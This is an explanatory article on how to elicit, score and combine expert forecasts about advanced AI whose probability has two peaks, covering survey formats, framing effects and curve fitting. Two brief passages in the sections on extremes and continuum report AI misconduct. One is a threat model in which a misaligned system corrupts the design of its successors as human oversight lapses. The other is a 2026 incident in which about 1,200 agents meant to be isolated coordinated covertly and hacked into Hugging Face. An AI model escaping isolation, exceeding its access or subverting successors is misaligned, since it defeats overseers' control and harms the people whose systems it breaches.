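# Eliciting, Scoring and Combining Two-Peaked Expert Forecasts of Advanced AI

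## What a two-peaked forecast is and where the peaks come from

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities, adding up to 100%, to the possible values of something unknown, such as the growth rate of the economy in 2050 or the year in which a technology arrives. Most such forecasts have a single peak at the most likely value, and the probability falls on either side of it. A two-peaked (bimodal) forecast has two separate regions of high probability with a region of low probability between them. Some forecasts of advanced AI have this shape because some accounts of where the technology is heading end in extremes. For example, AI might either transform the economy or barely change it, and people might either keep control of very capable systems or lose it permanently. Other accounts lead to a broad middle range of outcomes. Asking each expert for one best guess can't record both kinds of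 forecast, so anyone who collects forecasts on the subject needs a method that can.

Much of the evidence comes from two projects of the Forecasting Research Institute. The first is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey. Its first three rounds drew 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who have top records in earlier and mostly geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. The second project is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts spent four months forecasting catastrophic and existential risks. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, the tournament had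 four stages and rewarded participants both for accuracy and for writing reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

### One example and the terms it needs

In an invented example, a forecaster predicts annual GDP growth some decades from now by considering two possible worlds. The forecaster gives a 60% probability to a world where AI is one more useful technology and growth follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The other 40% goes to a world where AI takes over most work, including research, and growth is also normally distributed, with a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 3 points.

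A density is a curve whose area over any range gives the probability of that range. Here it looks like a tall, narrow hill on the left, then nearly flat ground, then a lower, wider hill on the right. The left hill holds one and a half times as much probability as the right one, but it is four and a half times as tall because it covers a narrower range. Statisticians call such a forecast a mixture. Drawing a growth rate from it means first picking one of the two worlds, with 60 to 40 odds, and then drawing from that world's distribution. A mixture does not always have two peaks. For example, an equal-weight mixture of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation has only one peak unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart.

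The mean is the probability-weighted average, 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 15 = 7.5%, but the forecaster gives only about half a percent of probability to growth between 6.5% and 8.5%. The mode, the highest point of the density, is 2.5% and does not reflect the second peak. The median, with half the probability on each side, is about 3.5%, on the right-hand slope of the first peak, and it is sensitive to the weights on the two peaks. If the forecaster raises the weight of the fast world from 40% to 55%, the mean rises from 7.5% to 9.4%, while the median rises from about 3.5% to about 11%.

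The cumulative distribution function (CDF) gives, for each value, the probability that growth is at or below it. In the example, it climbs steeply to about 0.60 at 5% growth, runs almost level until 9%, and then climbs again, so the valley in the density appears as a plateau in the CDF. A quantile is the value at which the CDF reaches a given probability. The 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles are 2.3%, 3.5% and 14.0%. Because of the plateau, the 59% quantile is 4.6% but the 61% quantile is 9.1%.

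### Four situations that look alike

The same two-peaked curve can come from one person who holds the whole mixture, or from averaging a group in which nobody's own forecast has two peaks. Suppose six of ten experts expect the slow world and hold only the left-hand bell curve, while the other four hold only the right-hand one. The average of their ten densities is exactly the invented forecast.

The two cases differ in the source of the spread. The total variance of a pooled forecast is the average of the individual variances (within-forecaster uncertainty) plus the variance of the individual means (between-forecaster disagreement). The example has a total variance of 41.7. In the divided crowd, within-forecaster uncertainty contributes 4.2 and disagreement contributes 37.5, or 90% of the total. If all ten experts held the full mixture, disagreement would contribute nothing, but the pooled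 chart would look the same. Murphy and colleagues split LEAP's forecasts in this way and found the two sources about equal, with 49% of the variance within forecasters and 51% between them. A pooled forecast with a nearly even split can have either one peak or two.

Opposing camps do exist. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in two groups. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The organisers chose people who disagreed, so the gap does not measure how the field as a whole divides. LEAP's broader panel also disagreed widely. The top quarter of its experts expected AI-discovered drugs to earn most of the sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected less than 10%. These quartiles show wide disagreement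 but not necessarily two camps, because the middle half of the experts may have given forecasts spread across the range between them.

Some of the gap between forecasts arises because people use the same term for different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that definitions explain only part of the gap, since people with similar training who look at the same data in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions. Familiarity with the arguments may matter too. In the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned, though this correlation doesn't show which came first. Different camps can also make similar forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters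 Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some LEAP panellists who forecast high company valuations and rapid data-centre construction pointed to a bubble, while others pointed to better AI agents.

Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that the right response to lasting expert disagreement about AI timing is to hold a broad distribution oneself. A broad distribution can have one peak or two. When experts are split into two camps, someone who thinks one camp must be right will end up with two peaks, while someone who thinks each camp is partly right may end up with a single wide peak.

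Questions about dates add another shape, a lump of probability at "never". In April and May 2026, LEAP asked whether, before 2100, most of its panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The question defined AGI roughly as affordable AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave 80%. Conditional on this happening, the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Someone with exactly these numbers would have a CDF that reaches 20% in 2039, 40% in 2050 and 60% in 2065, and stops at 80% in 2100. The other 20% belongs to "not by then", which covers both 2101 and never. This lump is not a second peak, because it has no width and no date at its centre. It does make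 the person's overall median later than the conditional median of 2050, placing it between 2050 and 2065.

A forecast of a yes-or-no event is a single probability, so it can't have two peaks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), for example, experts give a catastrophe involving AI a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050, and each number is the entire forecast for its date. A chart of such a forecast has one bar for "no" and one for "yes", but so does a chart of any yes-or-no event, even a coin toss. A person torn between two theories still has only one probability to report. If one theory implies a 1% chance and the other 41%, and both seem equally likely, the chance of the event is 21%. Different people's probabilities can form two clusters, as in the adversarial study with its 20% and 0.12%, but that is another case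 of a divided crowd.

### Reasons to expect extremes

The best-developed argument concerns feedback. AI systems already do part of the research that produces better AI systems. If they came to do all of it, each improvement would enlarge the workforce that makes the next one. Chan, Winter and colleagues model this loop in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the effective amount of research labour. Then

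dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Under full automation the labour is itself AI, so E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Everything then turns on the ratio r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each doubling of quality comes sooner than the one before; if r is below 1, each takes longer and progress fades. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has the same kind of cut-off for a model with separate returns to efficiency and capability: an explosion if and only if the binding one exceeds 1, and steady growth at exactly 1.

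A cut-off of this kind can turn a one-humped belief into a two-humped one. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r by Ho and Whitfill for three subfields of AI research. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, the first two of which include 1. A forecaster whose belief about r is spread smoothly over such a range, and who trusts the formula over the long run, has to expect either a runaway or a fizzle, because steady growth requires r to equal 1 almost exactly. The estimates are fragile because they come from years in which computing power grew along with software, which probably biases them upwards, and because they leave out some kinds of improvement, which biases them downwards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also treats the evidence on whether r exceeds 1 as inconclusive,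 and cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of human-level AI.

Some economic growth models include a version of this loop, in which growth rates keep rising when AI automates both production and research. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) notes that Erdil and Besiroglu put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about one half, provided that someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

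Thresholds can matter even without feedback in research. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) analyses a system whose controlling variable fluctuates randomly near a critical point, where a small fluctuation can trigger a sudden, very large change. The analysis is theoretical and does not identify where such a point would lie for real AI systems.

Irreversibility is another source of two peaks. If people can correct a mistake, intermediate outcomes are possible, in which things go badly for a while and then improve. A permanent loss of control cannot be undone, so outcomes divide according to whether it happens. Chan and colleagues describe how it might happen. As humans do less of the research, they lose the skill and opportunity to notice faults, and a misaligned system (one with aims its makers did not intend) could corrupt the design of its successors.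 *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* presents the simplest version of the two-peaked view as a position to reject. In that version, somebody builds an immensely powerful AI, and the result is close to utopia if they have aligned it and everyone's death if they have not.

### Reasons to expect a continuum

Over a finite horizon, the feedback formula itself produces a smaller gap than its cut-off at r = 1 suggests. Chan and colleagues start from software quality that doubles in 4.5 months. At the average of the central estimates, nine further doublings, starting at that pace and accelerating, take about 17 months. They take 40 months with r at exactly 1, and about 75 with r at 0.8 and β unchanged. These times differ widely, but they vary smoothly with r. The two sides of the threshold separate fully only if the formula holds for a long time.

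Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that it would. Ord traces the sharp divide to the habit of modelling the rate of improvement as depending on a power of A. With a power of 1, growth is exponential, and with any higher power, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Other formulas fall in between. For example, a rate proportional to A × log(A) gives growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. The generation time, which is how long one turn of the loop takes, matters more than the formula. If it cannot fall below some minimum, A cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however much each turn adds. Ord sketches a path on which growth accelerates, settles into a faster exponential at machine speed, and then levels off at a ceiling that hardware, training data or the underlying method may set. If growth levelled off early,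 the outcome would fall between the two peaks, but a high ceiling would still leave it extreme. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to widen the right-hand peak than to put more probability between the peaks.

Ord also warns that the shape of a forecast depends on the measure. As a system's reliability approaches 100%, its mean time between failures goes to infinity. Quantiles carry over from one scale to the other, but the number of peaks in the density may change, so a claim that a forecast of AI capability has two peaks is incomplete without the scale.

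The next argument concerns bottlenecks. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, some tasks may be hard to automate, and progress in fields such as biology may have to wait for slow experiments. If these bottlenecks slow progress by different amounts, they produce a range of speeds. One bottleneck, however, is closer to all-or-nothing. Based on the limited data that Chan and colleagues cite, a software-driven explosion is impossible if research experiments need proportionally more computing power as frontier models grow, and nobody yet knows whether they do.

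The rest of the economy can limit how much capable AI raises measured growth. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed forecast growth close to historical trends, citing slow adoption, ageing populations, infrastructure bottlenecks and policy responses. Even in a scenario where AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, they expected growth of about 3.5%. In the invented example, that is one percentage point above the centre of the low hill and far below the high one. Published estimates of AI's yearly addition to productivity growth rise from 0.07 percentage points (Acemoglu) to 0.25–0.6 (Filippucci, Gal and Schief) and 0.5–1.3 (Aghion and Bunel). There is then a large gap between these estimates and models of full automation, which produce growth above 18% a year. Those models assume much more capable AI, so the gap partly reflects a difference in premises.

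Policy can directly affect the extreme outcomes. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limits on how far capabilities may rise within a given period, which would slow a runaway rise without stopping it. Failures of control have also been partial so far. In 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board and hacked into the company Hugging Face. The incident led to investigations but not to a permanent loss of control. It is weak evidence about far more capable systems, for which the argument from irreversibility remains the most direct reason to expect two separate outcomes.

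LEAP asked experts how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale of technological importance. Their average forecast peaked at level 8, a "technology of the century" such as electricity, which got 35%. Level 9 got 24% and level 10 got 11%. Averaging probabilities preserves any peaks that most panellists share, so few of them can have held a forecast split between a modest effect and an epochal one. But the scale measures the size of the impact, not its direction, so a catastrophe and a golden age could both be rated level 10.

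## Choosing an answer format that can hold two peaks

The forecaster in the invented example has a two-peaked belief about growth, but whoever runs the exercise sees only what the questionnaire lets the forecaster enter. The table shows this belief, with 60% on the slow world and 40% on the fast one, in five common formats.

| Format | What the invented forecaster enters | Is the gap visible? |
|---|---|---|
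| Three quantiles (10%, 50%, 90%) | 1.5, 3.5 and 17.0% growth | No |
| Five quantiles (5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95%) | 1.1, 2.3, 3.5, 14.0 and 18.5% growth | Yes, but only just |
| Probabilities for bins (below 5%, 5–10%, 10–15%, 15–20%, above 20%) | 60, 2, 18, 18 and 2% | Yes |
| Twenty chips in the same bins | 12, 0, 4, 4 and 0 chips | Yes |
| Weighted component curves | Centres 2.5 and 15, widths 1 and 3, weights 60 and 40 | Yes |

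### Quantiles

In a quantile format, the organiser fixes the probabilities and the respondent supplies the values. Giving three values per question takes little work, which matters in a long survey. LEAP asks for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, and Murphy and colleagues report that its experts still spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, including time spent writing their reasons.

Nobody can recover the gap from the three values 1.5, 3.5 and 17.0, because a curve with a single peak can fit all of them exactly. One such curve is a lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) shifted to start at 1.2%, with its peak at 1.4% and a long tail to the right. It puts a 16% probability on growth between 5% and 9%, while the forecaster puts 1.3% there. For a quantity without fixed limits, some single-peaked curve will always fit three quantiles. A gap shows up only when one interval holds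 less probability per percentage point than the intervals on both sides of it, and three quantiles mark off only two intervals with known ends.

Five quantiles mark off four intervals, which is enough to show both peaks here. The forecaster puts 25% of the probability between 3.5% and 14.0%, which is about 2.4% per point of growth, and 20% between 14.0% and 18.5%, which is about 4.5% per point. No single-peaked density can fall and then rise like that. This works only if at least two of the quantiles are inside the smaller peak. If the forecaster gave the fast world 20% instead of 40%, the five values would be 1.0, 2.0, 2.8, 4.0 and 17.0, which would look like one peak with a long tail. With this set of quantiles, a second peak that holds less than a quarter of the probability can go unnoticed.

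Near an even split, a small change in the weights can move the median across the whole valley between the peaks. Suppose the weights on the slow and fast worlds move from 52/48 to 48/52. The median goes from 4.3% to 9.7%, while the mean moves only from 8.5% to 9.0%, the 10% quantile from 1.6% to 1.7%, and the 90% quantile from 17.4% to 17.6%. At exactly 50/50 the median is 5.6%, a growth rate that the forecaster considers very unlikely. Few people can tell a 48% belief from a 52% one, so an organiser who tracks only medians from one survey to the next may report a large change of view that is only noise.

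Some respondents also misunderstand the task. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which some people typed their five values in descending order and others entered values that rose and then fell, as though drawing a bell curve. Survey software can catch both mistakes by rejecting values that are out of order.

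### Fixed values, bins and chips

The reverse format fixes the values and asks for probabilities. The organiser can ask for cumulative probabilities (the chance that growth is at or below 5%, then 10%, and so on) or for the probability of each bin. Either way, the valley appears directly, as a 2% bin between bins of 60% and 18%. The respondent has to make the bin probabilities add up to 100%, which is easier with a running total on the screen.

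The risk is that the organiser chooses the wrong bins. An economist thinking of past growth rates might offer "below 1%", "1–2%", "2–3%", "3–4%" and "above 4%". The invented forecaster would then put 44% in the last bin, and readers couldn't tell whether that meant 5% growth or 15%. Respondents may also take the bins as a hint about which answers are reasonable. To avoid building one camp's view into the question, an organiser can first ask a few people from each camp for their highest and lowest plausible values, then set bins that extend beyond the full range of their answers.

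Chips are a physical or on-screen version of the same idea. In the "roulette" method of SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a protocol for interviewing experts), the expert places chips of equal probability in a grid of bins and sees the shape build up. Two stacks with empty bins between them make a two-peaked belief obvious to both the expert and the facilitator, who can ask about it immediately. With twenty chips, however, each chip is worth 5%, so the grid can't show the 2% in the valley or the 2% above 20% growth. That hardly matters for the shape of a growth forecast, but it rules the method out for a catastrophe with a probability of 1%. If the facilitator then fits a standard single-peaked curve to the chips, the fit removes the gap the expert drew. Keeping the histogram or fitting a mixture avoids this.

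Zhu and colleagues compared quantiles with bins by asking 1,147 people, recruited online, about ordinary quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble on a future date. Participants answered the same questions in both formats, several surveys apart. Quantiles gave a more consistent measure of skill. The correlation between people's accuracy scores in the first and fifth surveys was 0.58 with quantiles and 0.26 with bins. Scores from the surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in accuracy on those two surveys with quantiles, but only 17% with bins. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend quantiles, especially to organisers who want to find good forecasters.

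That advice only partly applies to two-peaked questions. A format can rank forecasters reliably and still record the shape of their beliefs badly, and the experiment did not test whether people with two-peaked beliefs could express them. The two formats also used different scoring formulas. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, bin scores bunched together whenever the outcome was unsurprising, so the scoring may explain some of the difference in reliability. An organiser who needs both reliable rankings and an accurate record of the shape of beliefs could use bins for the few questions where two peaks are likely and quantiles for the rest.

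### Component curves and free drawing

Forecasting websites such as Metaculus let people build the curve itself. Metaculus users drag a slider to position and stretch a bell curve over a range of values or dates. To spread the forecast over separate parts of the range, they can add more curves, up to four in all, and give each one a weight. The invented forecaster needs two: a narrow curve at 2.5% with a weight of 60 and a wider one at 15% with a weight of 40. Of the formats in the table, this one is closest to how this person thinks about the question.

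Metaculus' *New feature*, the platform's original announcement, said forecasters could use up to five curves. It explained that the earlier controls recorded only a central value and a range, although the most likely values sometimes lie at opposite ends. An older update, Metaculus' *Numerical question updates*, had replaced the normal curve with the logistic, which has heavier tails. In the invented example, logistic curves with the same centres and standard deviations would raise the probability of growth between 5% and 9% only from 1.3% to 1.6%, so the valley between the peaks would remain. The same update let forecasters assign probability to values outside the displayed range, so they could include "later than this, or never" in their answer to a date question.

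Component curves take more work than three quantiles. The forecaster has to set two centres, two widths and a weight, and understand that the weight is a probability, not a measure of confidence. Everyone also starts with one curve by default, and someone in a hurry may stretch it across both peaks instead of adding a second. A single wide curve on such a platform is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster expects a middle outcome. An organiser who builds a similar tool can reduce this problem by showing an example with two curves before the first question.

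Free drawing lets forecasters draw a distribution of any shape, with any number of peaks. The forecasting tool in Swift Centre's *When a question is in Forecasting* starts with a logistic curve, but users who need more control can switch to drawing their own. An unsteady hand can add small bumps that don't reflect the forecaster's beliefs, so it helps to show the forecaster the probability in each region and ask for confirmation.

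### Ordered categories

Ordered categories suit questions that have no natural unit. The main example in AI forecasting is the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised and LEAP used for its question about the impact of AI by 2040. Each level has a description and examples. Credit cards are at level 7, as a "technology of the decade", and the rise of humans is at level 10. Respondents divide 100% among the levels, so a person who expects either a modest effect or an enormous one can put 50% on level 6 and 50% on level 10. Respondents have to read the descriptions carefully and give up to ten numbers.

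A second peak is most likely to disappear when somebody summarises the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the responses of 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the question in both 2025 and 2026. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The person with 50% on level 6 and 50% on level 10 has an expected level of 8, the same as someone certain of level 8. The institute also reported each person's most probable level. Level 8 was the top choice of 38% of the experts in 2025 and 53% in 2026, while the superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8. The most probable level shows only a person's higher peak and, like the median, can switch from one peak to the other when the weights barely change.

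The levels are not equal steps either. Nobody can say whether the distance from credit cards to electricity is the same as that from electricity to agriculture, so an empty level between two occupied ones has no measurable width. Merging or splitting levels can also create or remove a peak. An organiser should therefore publish the full set of probabilities and use the same levels in every survey.

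### What framing did in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The choice between fixing probabilities and fixing values can change people's forecasts as well as how they express them. Much of the evidence on AI comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large survey of AI researchers that ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 round. For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half gave the number of years until the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities version). The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years version).

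The fixed-years version produced later forecasts. One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. With fixed probabilities, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. With fixed years, the median answer was 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years. For the automation of retail sales work, the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance by 2043. About 85% of the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% point at that date or earlier.

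A change of wording had an even larger effect. The survey also asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. As the survey paper points out, machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Yet with fixed probabilities, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for all tasks and 70 years for all occupations. With fixed years, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. Fitting curves to the answers and averaging them gave median dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years.

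The two questions also differed in other ways. Only the version about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the version about occupations followed a series of questions on particular jobs. Thinking about surgeons and lorry drivers one by one may make full automation seem further away. Whatever the cause, an organiser who gives each wording to half a panel and then pools the answers may see two clusters of dates and mistake them for two camps, even if both halves hold the same beliefs. Adamczewski notes that a purist might describe expert opinion here as undefined or unstable rather than as a disagreement between experts.

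Adamczewski nevertheless recommends combining the two questions, with equal weight, into one headline forecast, because readers otherwise choose which result to report. Of the 20 articles citing the survey that Adamczewski checked, seven reported a date for either milestone. Six of those gave only the result for tasks, and one also gave the later result for occupations. Combining the questions prevents this selection, but the combined curve blends answers to different questions, so the separate results need to stay available. Anyone studying peaks especially needs them, because the individual probabilities for full automation by 2080 or 2100 form one cluster near 0% and another near 100%.

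The fixed-probabilities version also has the defect of requiring a date even from someone who thinks the milestone may never arrive. When asked how many years it would take for full automation to have a 50% chance, respondents gave a mean answer of about 784,000 and a median of 70. Some must have entered enormous numbers, possibly to mean "never".

### Fitting a curve to three answers

To get a probability for every year, the survey fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers. The gamma is a distribution over positive quantities whose density either has a single peak or falls steadily. It has two parameters, a shape k and a scale θ, and its CDF at time t depends only on k and t/θ. Two answers are enough to fix both parameters, and the resulting curve generally does not pass through the third.

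The invented forecast shows how much this can matter, although it covers growth rather than years. A gamma curve that matches its 10% and 50% quantiles, growth of 1.5% and 3.5%, puts the 90% quantile at about 6.6%, not the forecaster's 17%. The curve gives growth above 10% a chance of about 1%, where the forecaster gave 38%, so it almost eliminates the fast world. If the curve matches the 10% and 90% quantiles instead, its median is about 6.3%, in the middle of the valley between the peaks.

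When a fitted curve cannot match all three points, the fitting rule determines where the errors fall. The survey's fitting method minimised the sum of (p − q)², where p is the probability the respondent gave at a certain date and q is the probability on the fitted curve. Under that rule, an error of 5 percentage points counts the same at 50% as at 99%, although it changes the odds far more at 99%. Adamczewski found that when the fit was difficult, the curve often matched two answers closely and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave more than 99.9%, multiplying the odds by 777. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor.

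A better rule is the log loss, −Σ[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)], which penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. It avoided the worst distortions, but a two-parameter curve still can't pass through three arbitrary points. Adamczewski therefore used flexible curves that pass through every answer exactly.

For the survey as a whole, the improvement made almost no difference. The aggregate forecast barely changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma with flexible curves, changed the fitting rule, or tried other standard families such as the Weibull. One likely reason is that most of the individual fits were acceptable to begin with, though Adamczewski does not claim to understand fully why the effect was so small. (The choice between a mean and a median across respondents mattered much more.)

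This result is reassuring about the survey's headline dates, but it does not show that curve fitting is harmless for two-peaked forecasts, because an aggregate over many people can stay the same while the shapes of individual forecasts change a great deal. Even a flexible curve adds only a smooth path between the recorded answers. If the three answers are 1.5, 3.5 and 17.0, a curve that passes exactly through them reproduces the respondent's numbers but not the valley between the two peaks. Recovering the valley requires more answers in the right places, whichever curve is used.

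### Percentages and odds for very small risks

The answer format affects the probabilities people give in response to yes-or-no questions about catastrophe. During the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the organisers also surveyed several hundred members of the public. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, discusses the results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Asked in the ordinary way, the public gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and 5% for extinction from any cause. These figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

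The organisers then gave the same people a different questionnaire. It listed about ten events with known probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2) and death by lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime), and asked for each risk in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller than the original 2%, and the median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million.

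The questionnaire changed both the form of the number and the list of examples, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A follow-up suggests that the examples mattered. When the organisers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people gave the lowest figure that remained. Karger suggests that these respondents may be badly calibrated, or may be using the number to express that the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is a literal estimate of the risk. To isolate the effect of odds, an organiser would need to randomly assign respondents to four groups, two answering in percentages and two in odds, with examples shown to one group of each pair.

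Research on communicating risk gives some reason to expect that the answer format alone could change people's answers. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see a "5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20", although the two are equal. Someone who wants to convey a certain level of worry might therefore give a smaller probability when answering in odds. But that research is about how people read numbers, not how they produce them, and it gives no reason to expect answers to differ by a factor of several hundred thousand.

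By September 2024 the institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or AI experts. People who have already settled on a figure may move less than the public did, but even a small fraction of that effect would matter. A drop from 2% to 1 in 10,000 is a factor of 200, the same order of magnitude as the ratio between the concerned and sceptical groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' adversarial study. If two groups answered in different formats, that difference alone could make them look far apart or close together.

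Answer formats can be compared by testing them on questions with known answers. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million, then revised this to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. One anecdote can't establish that reference points help, and the institute had begun a larger experiment to test whether they do. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking do produce more accurate forecasts of rare events. It is harder to establish whether this advantage carries over to extinction, which has no comparable base rate.

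Software can set a floor as well. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 1 in 30 million has to enter 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. The difference is negligible for everyday questions, but on a question about extinction the floor can push very different beliefs into one cluster at the bottom of the scale. An organiser can avoid this by accepting typed probabilities of any size and showing each answer as both a percentage and a "1 in N" chance, so that someone who enters 0.1% also sees "1 in 1,000" and can correct it.

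## Splitting the question into scenarios, conditions and "never"

A forecaster who has two worlds in mind can answer a separate question about each. The organiser first names the fork, the event that decides which world comes about, and asks for its probability. The forecaster then gives a distribution for each branch, as if that branch were certain to happen. Finally, the organiser recombines the answers using the law of total probability:

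F(x) = p × F₁(x) + (1 − p) × F₂(x),

where p is the probability of the first branch, F₁ and F₂ are the CDFs on the two branches, and F is the CDF of the whole forecast.

In the invented example, the fork is whether AI takes over most work, including research, and the forecaster gives this a 40% probability. The forecaster's 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for growth are 11.2, 15.0 and 18.8% if it happens, and 1.2, 2.5 and 3.8% if it doesn't. The organiser can recover both peaks from these seven numbers, even by fitting an ordinary bell curve to each branch, because each branch has only one peak.

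The branches must cover every possibility without overlapping, and somebody must be able to tell afterwards which one happened. They should also differ in whatever the forecaster thinks separates the outcomes. If the forecaster believes growth depends on whether governments let AI run factories, splitting the question by AI test scores will leave two peaks inside each branch. Splitting a question does not by itself create two peaks, because if the forecasts for the branches overlap heavily, they combine into a single peak.

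Asking for the overall median as well exposes contradictions, even though the branches already imply it. The overall median must lie between the lowest and highest branch medians. At any value below all the branch medians, each branch's CDF is under 50%, so their weighted average is too. A stricter check uses the whole recombined curve. Suppose the invented forecaster gives an overall median of 8%. The branches put a 60% probability on growth at or below 8%, so the answers conflict. The organiser should show the forecaster both numbers and ask which answer to change, because the mistake could be in the overall median, a branch or the 40%.

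The overall mean equals the weighted average of the branch means, but this generally doesn't hold for medians. Here the weighted average of the branch medians is 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 15 = 7.5%, while the true overall median is about 3.5%. An organiser who required the two to match would reject the coherent forecaster and accept one whose overall median was in the valley between the two peaks.

### Dates that may never come

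LEAP's 2026 question about AGI has two parts: the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the date of that agreement if it happens. A system counts as AGI only if it outperforms strong professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because the panel's vote settles the question, the dates include any delay between such a system arriving and the panel agreeing that it has.

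The median expert's 80% and conditional quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065 give overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60% by those years. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. This is halfway between the 50% in 2050 and the 75% in 2065, so a straight line between those points puts the overall median at about 2057.

A reader could easily mistake 2050 for the overall median. The Forecasting Research Institute's own heading for this result refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" and omits the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. The gap between the conditional and overall medians grows quickly as the probability of AGI before 2100 falls. With the same conditional dates and a 60% probability, the overall median would come after 2065. Below 50%, the overall median would not fall before 2100. Even at 80%, the overall chance does not reach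 90% by then. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance of AGI by 2047 is about 40%.

These overall figures are approximate because each is the product of two group medians, which may come from different people. The table uses three invented experts to show how far off the product can be.

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050, overall |
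|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 28.5% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' own overall forecasts is 28.5%. The organiser has everyone's answers, so they can avoid this error by multiplying each expert's answers together first and then summarising the results.

Another weakness of the conditional median is that it gives a panellist who thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving this century as much influence as one who gives it 95%. In a mixture of the panel's forecasts, each person's conditional dates should count in proportion to the probability they gave to the condition, because someone who thinks AGI almost impossible contributes little probability to any date.

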